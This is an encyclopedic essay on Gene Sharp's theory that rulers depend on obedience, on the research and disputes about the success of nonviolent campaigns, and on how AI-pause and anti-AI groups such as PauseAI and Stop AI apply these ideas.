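# Gene Sharp's theory of nonviolent action in AI activism and in arguments about AI and political power

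## Why rulers depend on obedience, according to Gene Sharp

Gene Sharp (1928–2018) was an American political scientist who studied how unarmed people defeat armed governments. His main work, *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), rests on the claim that rulers have only as much power as other people's obedience and cooperation give them. In the debate about artificial intelligence, similar ideas serve as strategy for groups that want to pause or ban advanced AI, and are also used to express the fear that AI could free rulers from needing popular cooperation. Many people who use these ideas took them from Sharp's successors or arrived at them independently.

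Commentators usually call Sharp's claim the consent theory of power. He developed it over some fifteen years in Oslo, in Oxford and at Harvard, and published it in a 902-page book. *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* (Sharp, 2013), an abridgement from late in his life, omits nearly all the historical cases, which makes the argument easier to follow.

### The six sources of power

Sharp thought most people picture a government's power as a granite mountain, solid and more or less permanent. In a later book, *Social Power and Political Freedom* (1980), he argued that if power is a thing the ruler owns, opponents can try to change the owner, by election or coup. Failing that, they can only try to destroy that power, by revolution or war.

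Sharp rejected the picture for a reason he thought so basic that people often miss it. A ruler has no more power in his own body and mind than anyone else. His power to rule must therefore come from the society, and an observer can look for its sources. Sharp identified six of them.

| Source | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People's acceptance that the ruler has a right to command | Taxpayers who pay because they think the government is entitled to the money |
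| Human resources | The number of people who obey and help, their share of the population, and how they organise | Conscripts who report for duty |
| Skills and knowledge | What those people know how to do, and how well it meets the ruler's needs | Engineers who keep the power stations running |
| Intangible factors | Habits and attitudes toward obedience; a common faith, ideology or sense of mission | Soldiers who believe they are defending a sacred cause |
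| Material resources | Property, natural resources, money, the economic system, communication and transport | Oil that workers pump and ship |
| Sanctions | Punishments for disobedient subjects, and force for use against other rulers | Prisons, with guards to staff them |

Rulers usually have each of these sources only in part. The theory depends on the fact that people supply every source and could refuse to. During a coup in Berlin in March 1920, several sources failed at once. Wolfgang Kapp's forces held the capital and the elected government had fled. But workers went on general strike, bankers refused cheques that lacked government officials' signatures, and typists would not type Kapp's proclamations. The coup collapsed within four days.

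Sharp argued that even a ruler with many police depends on obedience, for two reasons. First, the police must themselves obey. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) argued that something other than punishment must hold the ruling group together, and so outsiders can try to influence it. Second, punishment works best when nearly everyone obeys, because officials can then find and punish the few who don't. Enforcement weakens as disobedience spreads. Tightening control doesn't free a ruler from this dependence, because he needs more helpers to control a society in more detail.

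People can therefore reduce a ruler's power by withholding what they supply, roughly in proportion to how much they withhold. Sharp described the extreme case in *The Technique of Nonviolent Action*, an essay on the Satyagraha Foundation's site. A ruler's army may still have its equipment and his cities may be undamaged, but if nobody carries out his orders, he is "simply another man".

### Why people obey

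Sharp listed seven overlapping reasons why people obey. Most people obey out of habit. They also fear sanctions and feel a moral obligation to obey. *Power and Struggle* (2008), the Center for the Working Poor's summary of Sharp's argument, traces this obligation to indoctrination by the state, the church and the media. Some people obey from self-interest, for money or prestige. Some identify with the ruler psychologically and feel the ruler's victories as their own, as nationalists do. People also carry out many commands out of indifference, without asking whether they are legitimate. Others lack confidence in themselves and would rather leave decisions to those above them. According to Sharp, officials and soldiers obey for the same reasons, but moral obligation and personal interest matter more for them.

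Fear seems the hardest of the seven reasons for obedience to overcome. Sharp answers that a threat works only if people give in to it. A government can shoot men who refuse to dig a ditch, but the ditch is still not dug. A man obeys if he walks to jail when ordered, but not if guards drag him there. Physical force can move people, hold them in place, or take their money and property. For almost everything else, a ruler needs people to be willing to act, and a threat makes them willing only if they fear the punishment more than they hate the command. Atack (2016), in *Transformative Nonviolence, Power and Social Change*, points out that Sharp, like Gandhi, knew how hard it is to persuade people to accept suffering for their refusal, and that both held only that people can choose to accept it.

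Sharp concluded that all government rests on consent, but he used the word unusually broadly. It covers both enthusiastic support and what he called "intimidated consent", the compliance of someone who cannot face the consequences of refusing. This definition makes the claim nearly true by definition, so pointing to a terrorised population does not refute it. A further claim, which could turn out to be false, is that enough people in the right positions can refuse for long enough, under punishment, to deprive the ruler of something he cannot do without.

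### Loci of power and the practical case for nonviolence

Isolated individuals almost never manage this, because a ruler can deal with them one at a time. Refusal on the necessary scale usually comes from groups and institutions that can act independently, which Sharp called loci (places) of power. His list in *Social Power and Political Freedom* includes families, religious bodies, occupational groups, villages, cities, smaller governmental bodies and political parties. Most are old and formal, but people can also build them during a conflict, as Hungarians did with their workers' councils in 1956.

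Strong loci restrain a ruler even when nobody is resisting, because he has to shape his policies to keep their cooperation. Where they are weak, the population is a mass of separate individuals and the ruler can do much as he likes, whatever the constitution says. Rulers therefore have a motive to destroy such bodies or, more often, to take away their independence without abolishing them. Sharp added that economic or social policy can do the same damage unintentionally.

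Sharp's account of power does not require anyone to be a pacifist. He had written a master's thesis on Gandhi and went to prison in 1953 for refusing to fight in the Korean War, but he argued for nonviolent action on the ground that it works. He took from Gandhi the idea that subjects must first undergo a change of will, in which they stop submitting passively, see that their own help keeps the regime going, and resolve to withdraw it. He left aside Gandhi's ethical commitment to nonviolence. Sharp observed that most people who have used nonviolent methods had no principled objection to violence and would have used it in other circumstances. They chose strikes, boycotts and other methods among the 198 he catalogued because they expected a better chance of winning.

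According to Sharp's theory, a regime depends on cooperation, so a campaign that reduces cooperation attacks what sustains the regime, while an armed campaign confronts it where it is usually strongest. The economist Thomas Schelling, who brought Sharp to Harvard, wrote in the introduction to Sharp's 1973 book that violent and nonviolent action are both techniques for making some conduct unrewarding and other conduct safe. He added that both can serve evil purposes.

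### Where is the ruler?

The best-known critique of Sharp's theory is by Brian Martin (1989), an Australian scholar of science and technology who is sympathetic to Sharp. He argued in the *Journal of Peace Research* that Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects without much justification, and that many of the systems that constrain people have no ruler to disobey.

Capitalism was his main example. The employees of a factory could in principle walk out and start production somewhere else, but the new site belongs to somebody, the police evict them, and the old employer hires replacements. No one has commanded this outcome, and the workers may not be united against it, since status, skill, gender and ethnicity divide them and many are living better than their parents did. Sharp's 1973 book has a chapter on 23 types of strike but doesn't examine capitalism as a system of power. Bureaucracy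 also fits Sharp's scheme badly, because almost everyone in an office has both superiors and subordinates. And upbringing, the division of labour, harassment and violence all sustain male dominance, so women can hardly end it by withdrawing consent.

Martin also argued that what people are able to refuse depends partly on the technology around them. A community that can feed and shelter itself without massive outside help is better able to resist an aggressor. Telephones and short-wave radio, which let people talk to each other, help resisters more than television, which only broadcasts to them. Technologies are also more useful to some groups than to others. Nuclear weapons, for example, can serve state elites but are useless to environmentalists, and even to the police. Martin granted that Sharp could include all this under "material resources", but the list of six sources offers no way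 to work out which technologies make a ruler more or less dependent on his subjects.

The theory therefore works best where there is an obvious oppressor. Martin noted the irony that Sharp has his largest following in liberal democracies, where the complexity of power limits the theory's relevance. His example was protesters at nuclear weapons sites, who could see themselves as acting for humanity against reckless rulers. Most of their fellow citizens did not see them that way, and the protesters could not use Sharp's account of power to judge whether blockading a base was a good way to change those citizens' view.

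### Whose consent?

A different objection accepts that there is a ruler but concerns whom he depends on. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Kate McGuinness (1993) tested the theory on relations between men and women and concluded that consent does not describe them. She drew on the political theorist Carole Pateman, who argued that the social contract tradition, to which McGuinness assigned Sharp, took for granted an earlier "sexual contract" that left women out as full individuals. People who lack the standing to give consent cannot withdraw it. McGuinness acknowledged that women have often resisted successfully, and took this as a sign that resistance can have another basis, such as consciousness-raising.

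McGuinness's second argument adapts a 1975 critique by Lewis Lipsitz and Herbert Kritzer, who argued that a ruler who wants only land or resources can kill or expel the inhabitants. They also argued that an occupier with enough troops can hold a country without its people's cooperation. By their account, one soldier for every ten inhabitants was enough in wartime Norway. McGuinness saw parallels in the appropriation of women's bodies and labour and in the use of sexual violence as a means of control. She also argued that consent presupposes a shared political culture, while women's lives often follow other rules. For example, a mother who withholds care as leverage harms the child she is caring for.

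At a later seminar on the article, McGuinness said she would now give Sharp more benefit of the doubt. She also said she had made male domination too monolithic and underrated women's capacity to resist. Another participant, Michael Randle, thought she had overstated the role of consent in Sharp's theory, compared with plain cooperation and compliance. That seems right, given how broadly Sharp used the word "consent".

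The argument taken from Lipsitz and Kritzer still holds after the correction. An occupier needs his own soldiers to obey, and Martin made the same point when Koen Koch objected that modern states concentrate too much power in their own machinery for popular withdrawal to matter. But the soldiers are not the people the occupier is oppressing. Howard Clark gave the seminar the then-current example of Kosovo, where Albanians made up 90 per cent of the population and were refusing to cooperate with Serbian rulers who did not need their cooperation. Sharp's reasoning establishes that every ruler depends on somebody, but not that he depends on the people he harms. Where he doesn't, they can win only by reaching the people he does depend on.

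### Power outside the state

Critics on the left have also attacked the politics they find in Sharp. *Change Agent*, an essay on the website nonsite.org, presents him as an early neoliberal. It emphasises his thirty years at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, where he worked among leading Cold War strategists with research money from the Department of Defense. Its more serious evidence comes from Sharp's own writing. He held that concentrated state power lies behind dictatorship, war and genocide, and he wanted to shift many of the state's tasks gradually to smaller, non-state bodies. The essay argues that this sounds much like privatisation, but concedes that he never spoke of markets or privatisation and that his prescription is ambiguous.

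Sharp's employer and funding have no bearing on whether rulers depend on obedience. He also did not want the state simply to retreat and leave private oppressors alone. In *Social Power and Political Freedom*, he denied that people should passively accept harmful institutions. He worried about the state abolishing such institutions and absorbing their power, with no new independent body to take their place.

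The charge is stronger where it overlaps with Martin's. Sharp's catalogue lists strikes by workers, lockouts by owners and refusals of credit by banks together as nonviolent methods, which makes sense for someone trying to bring down a government but much less for someone trying to raise wages. A large company can count as a locus of power that checks the ruler while it dominates its own workers. Small institutions are not necessarily democratic either. The essay's example is the slaveholding American South, whose planters opposed a strong federal government because it might free the people they enslaved. Weaker groups also sometimes need the state. Martin described how women used equal employment law against discriminatory practices that trade unions had supported. Unions are a clear example of a locus of power, but strengthening them would not have helped those women.

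### What a theory of power is for

Martin defended Sharp's theory after making most of these criticisms himself. He argued that the value of a theory of power depends on its purpose. A complex theory works well for advancing the careers of scholars who observe society from the outside, but for people who want to change something, a simple theory that captures the basic point may be worth more than a sophisticated one that nobody can apply. Structural theories offer little guidance on what to do next, and Martin thought they could end in "paralysis of analysis". Organisers often know their own town or industry well enough to supply the structural analysis missing from Sharp's theory, even if they have never read any.

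This is a good defence of Sharp as a teacher of activists, and it helps explain why training sessions use his work and political science departments mostly do not. It is a weaker defence of the theory, which relies heavily on organisers already knowing who supplies what to whom, which groups could stop supplying it, and who could replace them. Martin acknowledged that organisers will not always know these things.

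## Sharp's 198 methods and the evidence on nonviolent campaigns

Sharp gave organisers a long list of things people can do or refuse to do, and left them to work out who should do what. The list fills the second volume of his 1973 book, with historical examples of each method. *198 Methods of Nonviolent Action*, a leaflet from the Albert Einstein Institution, which Sharp founded, numbers the methods and sorts them into protest and persuasion, noncooperation, and nonviolent intervention. Noncooperation, shown in the three middle rows of the table below, accounts for 103 of the 198 methods.

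| Class | Number of methods | Examples, with Sharp's numbering | What the opponent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest and persuasion | 54 | Marches (38), mock funerals (44), renouncing honours (53) | The appearance that people accept him |
| Social noncooperation | 16 | Social boycott (55), student strike (62) | Prestige, and the normal running of institutions |
| Economic noncooperation | 49 | Withdrawing bank deposits (86), slowdown strike (110) | Labour, goods and money |
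| Political noncooperation | 38 | Refusing to help enforcement agents (129), mutiny (148) | Administration, and the means to punish |
| Nonviolent intervention | 41 | Sit-in (162), overloading facilities (175), parallel government (198) | Control of a place, a system or, at the extreme, the state's own functions |

A march can embarrass a ruler, show people that others share their view, and recruit them for more demanding action, but if everyone goes back to work afterwards, he still has his taxes and his police. A strike or a tax refusal takes away something he needs, and it does more damage the longer it lasts and the harder the strikers are to replace. Intervention can work with far fewer people, since a few dozen can occupy an office. Sharp warned that it is harder to keep up and tends to bring faster and harsher repression.

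The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who has collected much of the data on nonviolent campaigns, told the Harvard Kennedy School podcast PolicyCast that there is no evidence that protests succeed on their own. Still, Sharp's classes are only a rough guide to how forceful a method is, because its effect depends heavily on who uses it. Only governments and their staff can use 21 of the methods, and a mutiny in one barracks in the capital may have more effect than a year of vigils.

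### Four ways to win

In 1973 Sharp described three mechanisms by which these methods bring about change. In conversion, the opponent comes to agree with the campaigners, which Sharp thought rare. In accommodation, the opponent still disagrees and could hold out, but decides he will lose less by giving way. Most successful strikes over pay end this way. In nonviolent coercion, he still wants to refuse but no longer can, because too many of the people who carry out his decisions have stopped doing so.

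Sharp's later work added disintegration, in which the opponent's organisation falls apart so completely that nobody is left to surrender. Kapp's four-day government in Berlin was close to disintegration when it ended.

Protest alone might convert an opponent or move him toward a concession, but coercion and disintegration require people to withhold cooperation or obstruct him. An opponent's room to compromise also depends on the demand. An employer can raise wages and remain an employer, but a dictator has much less room to accommodate opponents who want him gone.

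### Political jiu-jitsu

Rulers usually respond to serious noncooperation with force. Sharp argued that this can weaken their support, and called the effect political jiu-jitsu. He adapted the term from Richard Gregg, an American follower of Gandhi, who had written in 1935 of "moral jiu-jitsu", in which an attacker loses his moral balance when his victim won't hit back. In Sharp's version, when police beat people who remain disciplined and nonviolent, more of the aggrieved population may join in, outsiders may take the protesters' side, and some of the ruler's own supporters may stop helping him, even if the police themselves feel nothing.

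Nonviolent discipline among protesters matters because soldiers who fear for their lives have a reason to shoot and to stick together. Stephan and Chenoweth write in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) that repression backfires only if news of it reaches people who might care. Brian Martin has described how regimes try to prevent outrage over repression.

The jiu-jitsu effect also depends on the ruler's supporters minding the violence enough to turn against him. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on crowds demanding that Slobodan Milošević leave power. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), some of them later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. Soldiers who share no language, religion or relatives with the protesters are less likely to have that thought. Howard Clark raised this problem about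 Kosovo, and jiu-jitsu does not solve it.

### Counting campaigns from 1900 to 2006

For decades the case for Sharp's methods rested mainly on selected examples. Chenoweth, then finishing a doctorate on terrorism, heard many of these examples at a 2006 workshop but kept thinking of failures such as Hungary in 1956 and Tiananmen Square. Maria Stephan, another participant, proposed that they work together to test whether the methods worked.

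Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all were maximalist, meaning that they sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. Stephan and Chenoweth left out the American civil rights movement because it was not maximalist. They drew the nonviolent cases from the literature on civil resistance and asked experts what was missing. The violent cases came mainly from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Harvard Magazine describes a stricter window of one year from the campaign's peak, which makes India's independence struggle only a partial success.

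Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that when governments responded with violence, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely to succeed fully as violent ones. They explained the difference mainly by participation. More people can join a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a larger, more varied movement has more ties to the people the regime depends on.

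The results on defection are mixed. Large-scale defections by security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. They occurred in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns, against 32 per cent of successful violent ones, so nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without them. But when Stephan and Chenoweth tested whether nonviolent methods made such defections more likely, they found no significant effect. They suggested that their measure was too narrow because it ignored civil servants and other civilians, whose defections mattered in much of eastern Europe in 1989.

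Repression also had no significant effect on whether nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Nonviolent movements seem to survive repression better than armed ones do, but these data are not evidence that repression usually helps them.

### How strong is the comparison?

The most obvious worry is that the data omit failed nonviolent campaigns. Historians and journalists notice failed insurgencies, but they may record little about a nonviolent movement that the police break up in its second week. Stephan and Chenoweth called this the study's major limitation. Fabrice Lehoucq later identified 13 South American campaigns that he thought belonged in the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version had omitted some cases but replied that Lehoucq might be using different criteria. The data also omit some failed violent campaigns, because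 databases of wars seldom include armed groups that a state crushes before 1,000 people die.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the book-length version of their study, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) compared success rates under the extreme assumption that half of the violent campaigns were really failed nonviolent ones. Violent campaigns still did not have the higher success rate. However, this test used raw success rates. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, examined the book's eight regression models, which estimate the effect of nonviolence while controlling for various other factors. He could reproduce the estimates, but three of them were marked as highly statistically significant when they were not on their own. A footnote in the book explained that those marks applied to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together. In the model with the most controls,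 the estimated effect of nonviolence was 0.43 with a standard error of 0.68, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Part of this criticism can be answered. If nonviolence wins by attracting participants, then a model that holds participation constant removes much of the effect it is meant to measure. The three models that use all 323 campaigns give estimates between 1.08 and 1.26, with standard errors below 0.3, which is a clear advantage for nonviolence. But the two most comprehensive models had data for only 134 campaigns, and when Dworschak simulated the missing cases, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the finding.

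Campaigns that mix violent and nonviolent methods are also hard to classify. Stephan and Chenoweth classed a campaign as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence, and acknowledged that a single label simplifies mixed movements such as the African National Congress. If nonviolent campaigns tend to turn violent once they are losing, this rule counts their failures as failures of violent campaigns. Anisin (2021), in *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance*, objects to sorting campaigns into only two categories. He wants a separate category for "unarmed violence", such as rioting and stone-throwing, and argues that such violence can help campaigns succeed.

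Causation is even harder to establish because people don't choose their methods at random. They may take up arms where the state has closed every other route and protest peacefully where the government already looks weak, in which case the circumstances would explain some of the gap in success rates. The 2011 book uses instrumental variables to address this, meaning outside factors that are supposed to affect the outcome only through the choice of method. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, call the assumptions behind those models implausible. They also found misreported results that had made the data look more favourable to nonviolence. They concluded that the evidence does not support a strong, unconditional advantage for nonviolence, though it doesn't show nonviolence backfiring either.

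Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they responded with a working paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". The raw difference in success rates is large. Critics have shown that 53 and 26 per cent should not be read as the odds a given movement faces when it chooses its methods, but they have not shown that violence does better.

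### The 3.5% rule

The best-known finding in this research is the 3.5% rule, according to which no government has withstood a challenge where 3.5 per cent of its population mobilised during a peak event. In the United States that would be nearly 12 million people. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Chenoweth traced the figure, which is not in the book, to a later analysis for a TEDx talk in Boulder in 2013. Many activists, including the group Stop AI, have adopted the figure as a target.

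In 2019 Chenoweth was still saying that participation by 3.5 per cent of the population "guarantees" success. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), Chenoweth calls the rule a tendency rather than a law. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 failed although more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak, and Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as a second exception. Most successful movements never reached 3.5 per cent, so the figure isn't a minimum either.

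The more important caution is that the 3.5 per cent figure counts only the people who turn out. In a passage reproduced by the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, Chenoweth says that large turnouts usually have much broader public support behind them. A movement that got 3.5 per cent of people into the streets without that support would not resemble the cases behind the rule. Chenoweth also thinks that organisation, momentum and strategic leadership probably matter as much as size, and often come before it.

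### Why campaigns now fail more often

Nonviolent campaigns have become more common but less successful. Harvard Magazine reports that 65 per cent succeeded in the 1990s and fewer than 34 per cent have succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth wondered at first whether the number of new campaigns had distorted the figures, but armed campaigns have also become less effective.

Chenoweth points to several causes. Movements rely too much on street demonstrations, which signal less commitment now that organisers can assemble them quickly online. Governments criminalise protest, control information, and provoke violence to discredit their opponents. Chenoweth and Shay found in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (2022) that incidental violence by dissidents has become more common, though that does not establish who started the violence.

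Chenoweth thinks the decline in defections by security forces matters more. Rulers have learned from cases like Belgrade. They purge officers whose loyalty is in doubt and train the rest to resist appeals from the crowd. Some bring in outsiders, as when Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain. This fits Sharp's theory uncomfortably well, because if power depends on cooperation, a sensible ruler will look for helpers his subjects cannot reach. Chenoweth advises movements to try to win over the ruler's less reliable supporters, such as business elites, when the security forces won't defect.

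### Elected leaders and smaller demands

Many recent campaigns face an elected leader who is gradually weakening the courts, the press and the opposition. Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, argues that these leaders are often popular and that their voters may see attacks on institutions as majority rule. In Sharp's terms, such leaders still have a good deal of authority. Disruptive tactics can also damage the institutions protesters want to save, so movements need to work with political parties and win elections.

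*Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (Pinckney and Trilling, 2025) studied a random sample of backsliding periods, looking at "pillars of support". Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, defines these as the organisations that give a system its legitimacy, skills, money and coercive power. Civil resistance was associated with better protection of democracy, but it succeeded less often than it does against autocracies.

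Activists often cite figures that appear to come from this study. The Washington campaign group Free DC's page *About Non-Cooperation* describes a 2024 analysis of 35 cases between 1991 and 2021, but doesn't name it. According to the page, backsliding stopped in 51.7 per cent of cases with a civil resistance movement and 7.5 per cent of those without one. Noncooperation succeeded about 67 per cent of the time and verbal protest 33 per cent. These figures can't all be simple shares of the 35 cases, because no whole number of cases out of 35 or fewer comes to 7.5 per cent.

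Free DC presents noncooperation as something movements do. Pinckney and Trilling credit its success to people inside the pillars who had changed sides, such as officials or business leaders. Activists contributed most effectively through quiet diplomacy and building relationships with those people. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (2025) also found insiders more effective, ranking judges first, the bureaucracy second, and civil society and mass mobilisation third. Resistance by all three weakened as the ruling party gained control of the legislature.

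These campaigns, too, are about who governs and by what rules. Chenoweth and Kang (2026) point out in *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* that research has overwhelmingly studied such maximalist campaigns, although most mass movements want something smaller, such as a change in economic or environmental policy. Their new dataset covers 2,734 episodes of both kinds from 1955 to 2018, which should allow a proper comparison. Reform might be easier to win, because a government can grant it and stay in office, but harder to mobilise for, since few people will risk their jobs over a regulation. The 53 per cent success rate and the 3.5% rule come from struggles over who rules a country, so neither can be used to estimate the odds that a campaign will pass a law or stop a company from making a product.

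## Nonviolent action by groups that want to pause or ban advanced AI

Stop AI, a small San Francisco group, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. Applying the 3.5% rule, it plans to achieve this by bringing that share of Americans into peaceful protest. PauseAI, an older and larger group, wants a halt that could end once people know how to build such systems safely and under democratic control. It keeps its protests within the law and hopes voters will bring about the halt.

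### PauseAI's plan for a treaty

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat server. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, published in mid-2026, da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, explain how the group hopes to win. They start with a hypothetical politician who believes an expert's briefing but does nothing, because no voter has asked her to act. PauseAI met a real case in Brussels in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support.

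Da Rui and Fournes think that only a treaty would work, and that a treaty needs five things:

- voters who would reward leaders for signing it
- agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course
- enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive
- a technical and legal framework ready for use
- an organisation that can turn a sudden event into political action

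PauseAI says it can supply the voters, the political will and the readiness for a sudden event. It leaves the framework and agreement among elites mostly to experts and policy organisations.

In this plan, a march is a signal to politicians. Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly the idea that politicians notice a movement whose members look worthy, united, numerous and committed. They also adopt the American activist Bill Moyer's list of four roles that a movement needs: Citizens who understand the problem, Change Agents who organise them, Reformers who work inside institutions, and Rebels who defy authority from the margins. PauseAI sees itself as a Change Agent and rejects the role of Rebel, though it expects most readers to consider it a Rebel because it holds protests.

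The group has run on less than $600,000 since 2023 and has a presence in more than 15 countries. Its London march in February 2026, organised with other groups, drew about 300 people. A later march to Downing Street, on 21 November, drew about 1,000, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. These figures don't cover PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach, though several people who commented on the post doubted that the public would tell the two apart.

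### Stop AI and twelve million protesters

In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and to disband companies that exist only to build such models. It also asks for a complete ban on AI-generated text and images. OpenAI could not meet these demands and remain the same kind of company, though a government could meet them and stay in office. In Sharp's terms, the companies have almost no room for accommodation, so Stop AI has to coerce them or get a government to do it.

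*The AI safety movement needs normies*, in Transformer, estimates that a March 2026 protest in San Francisco by another group, Stop the AI Race, drew at most a couple of hundred people. Stop AI's target of nearly 12 million people is about 60,000 times as many.

Even if Stop AI gathered twelve million marchers, Chenoweth's rule might not apply. Stop AI calls the US government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI, which makes its campaign sound like the ones Chenoweth studied. But it doesn't want the government to fall. It says it cites Chenoweth's figure only to show the power of peaceful protest, and that it would prefer friendly relations with officials. Huge crowds have helped to bring down rulers partly because soldiers and officials stopped obeying, and it's hard to see what an American soldier or tax collector would refuse to do in support of an AI ban. Twelve million marchers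 would put pressure on Congress mainly as voters, which is PauseAI's theory of how to win rather than Stop AI's. About 155 million Americans voted in 2024, so a bloc of twelve million voting on this issue alone could decide a great many elections.

Stop AI also cites Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads, as a precedent. Stop AI credits the group with ending new oil and gas licences in the UK, with far less than 1 per cent of the population taking part. If that is right, a campaign can succeed with less than 3.5 per cent of the population. But it is hard to say how much the roadblocks contributed, because the Labour Party promised the policy in its manifesto and then won the 2024 election.

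The plan is to win in the United States first, because the leading companies are there, and then to help people in China and Russia resist their own governments. That order now looks riskier. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported in summer 2026 that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had reached the level of the best systems.

### Marches, walkouts and hunger strikes

Most of these groups' actions belong to Sharp's class of protest and persuasion. PauseAI's members march and write to politicians. On 5 December 2026, the British climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, a newer campaign about AI, led hundreds of people through London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

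Noncooperation is less common. The QuitGPT campaign asks people to delete ChatGPT, and its organisers reported more than 700,000 pledges in 2026. Irreplaceable called on Americans to join its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* on 20 October. The walkout's partners included National Nurses United, a trade union, and Evitable, a campaign group that the AI researcher David Krueger founded. Krueger argues that most people already oppose superintelligence but feel they can do nothing about it, so Evitable tries to show them that they still have power, at least for now. He wants governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

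Sharp listed walkouts twice, as a form of protest and as a short strike. The difference matters when the people walking out don't work for an AI company. A nurse who walks out takes labour away from a hospital, but OpenAI loses nothing unless the hospital then changes what it buys or politicians take notice.

Stop AI specialises in intervention. According to Morgan (2026) in UnHerd, its members have blocked entrances to AI companies' offices and chained doors shut, and some faced trial for blocking OpenAI's offices. They welcomed the trial as a chance to put the threat of extinction before a jury, and their public defender's office had Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, served with a subpoena while he was on stage. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder who had by then left the group, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and took only vitamins and electrolytes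 for 30 days. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London. The press covered both strikes, but neither company responded.

A hunger strike can move an opponent who cares what happens to the striker, or who needs the goodwill of people who care, but it doesn't stop any work. A blockade stops work only briefly. Stop AI believes that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks) by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. This seems wrong, because police remove blockaders, staff can work from home, and the computers in a data centre keep running while protesters block the gate.

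### Whose cooperation do AI companies need?

Few AI activists cite Sharp by name, and his ideas reach them through other writers. PauseAI's bibliography lists nothing by Sharp, but it includes works by Moyer and Tilly, as well as Mark and Paul Engler's *This Is an Uprising*, which discusses Sharp at length. Stop AI relies on Chenoweth. The Pacific Sun article *Resistance.ai* praises Sharp's catalogue of nonviolent methods, but it is about an AI tool that advises protesters, not a campaign against AI.

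The AI Resist List, which the journalist Karen Hao and several research groups launched in May 2026, echoes Sharp's theory most closely. According to its front page, AI development continues because of people's "active participation and tacit consent". The list sorts acts of resistance by nine "pillars of support", including funding, data, labour and adoption. Its makers took this scheme from Choose Democracy, an American group that opposes authoritarianism, and the term goes back to Sharp's associate Robert Helvey. The list's makers object to large-scale generative AI as a whole, and extinction is not their main concern. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes entries that range from an association of nearly 900 data labellers in Nairobi to a Japanese union that challenged IBM over its use of AI in setting wages.

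How much each pillar matters depends on how easily a company could do without that party's help, which a list of pillars doesn't show. The table applies Sharp's reasoning to AI companies in a way that neither he nor the campaigns have.

| Who | What they supply | Could a company replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Skills and knowledge | Only slowly, if many left at once |
| Chip makers | Computing hardware | Hardly at all for several years |
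| Landowners, utilities and local authorities | Sites, electricity and permits | Often, by building somewhere else |
| Customers | Revenue, and proof of demand | Individuals easily, large firms less so |
| Investors | Money to build ahead of profits | Only if others still expected a return |
| Governments | Legal permission, contracts and protection | Not within their own territory |

Most people who march for a pause appear in this table only as customers, or not at all.

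Chip making is the part of the AI supply chain with the fewest companies. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so if any one of the three stopped, the industry would stop. This overstates Nvidia's position, since Google trains models on chips of its own design, but TSMC and ASML are very hard to avoid. PauseAI proposes lobbying the three companies and the governments that have leverage over them. Lobbying the governments seems more likely to work, because the companies profit from the AI boom.

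In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google withdrew. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* counts this as a victory for coordinated dissent. The protest succeeded against Google, but the Pentagon found other contractors and continued the programme.

Hollywood's writers had more leverage in 2023, because the studios could not easily make new programmes without them. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, their strike lasted 148 days and, with other unions joining in, halted much of the American film and television industry. The writers won contractual limits on how studios could use AI. But studios are customers of AI companies, so these limits did not restrict the development of the technology.

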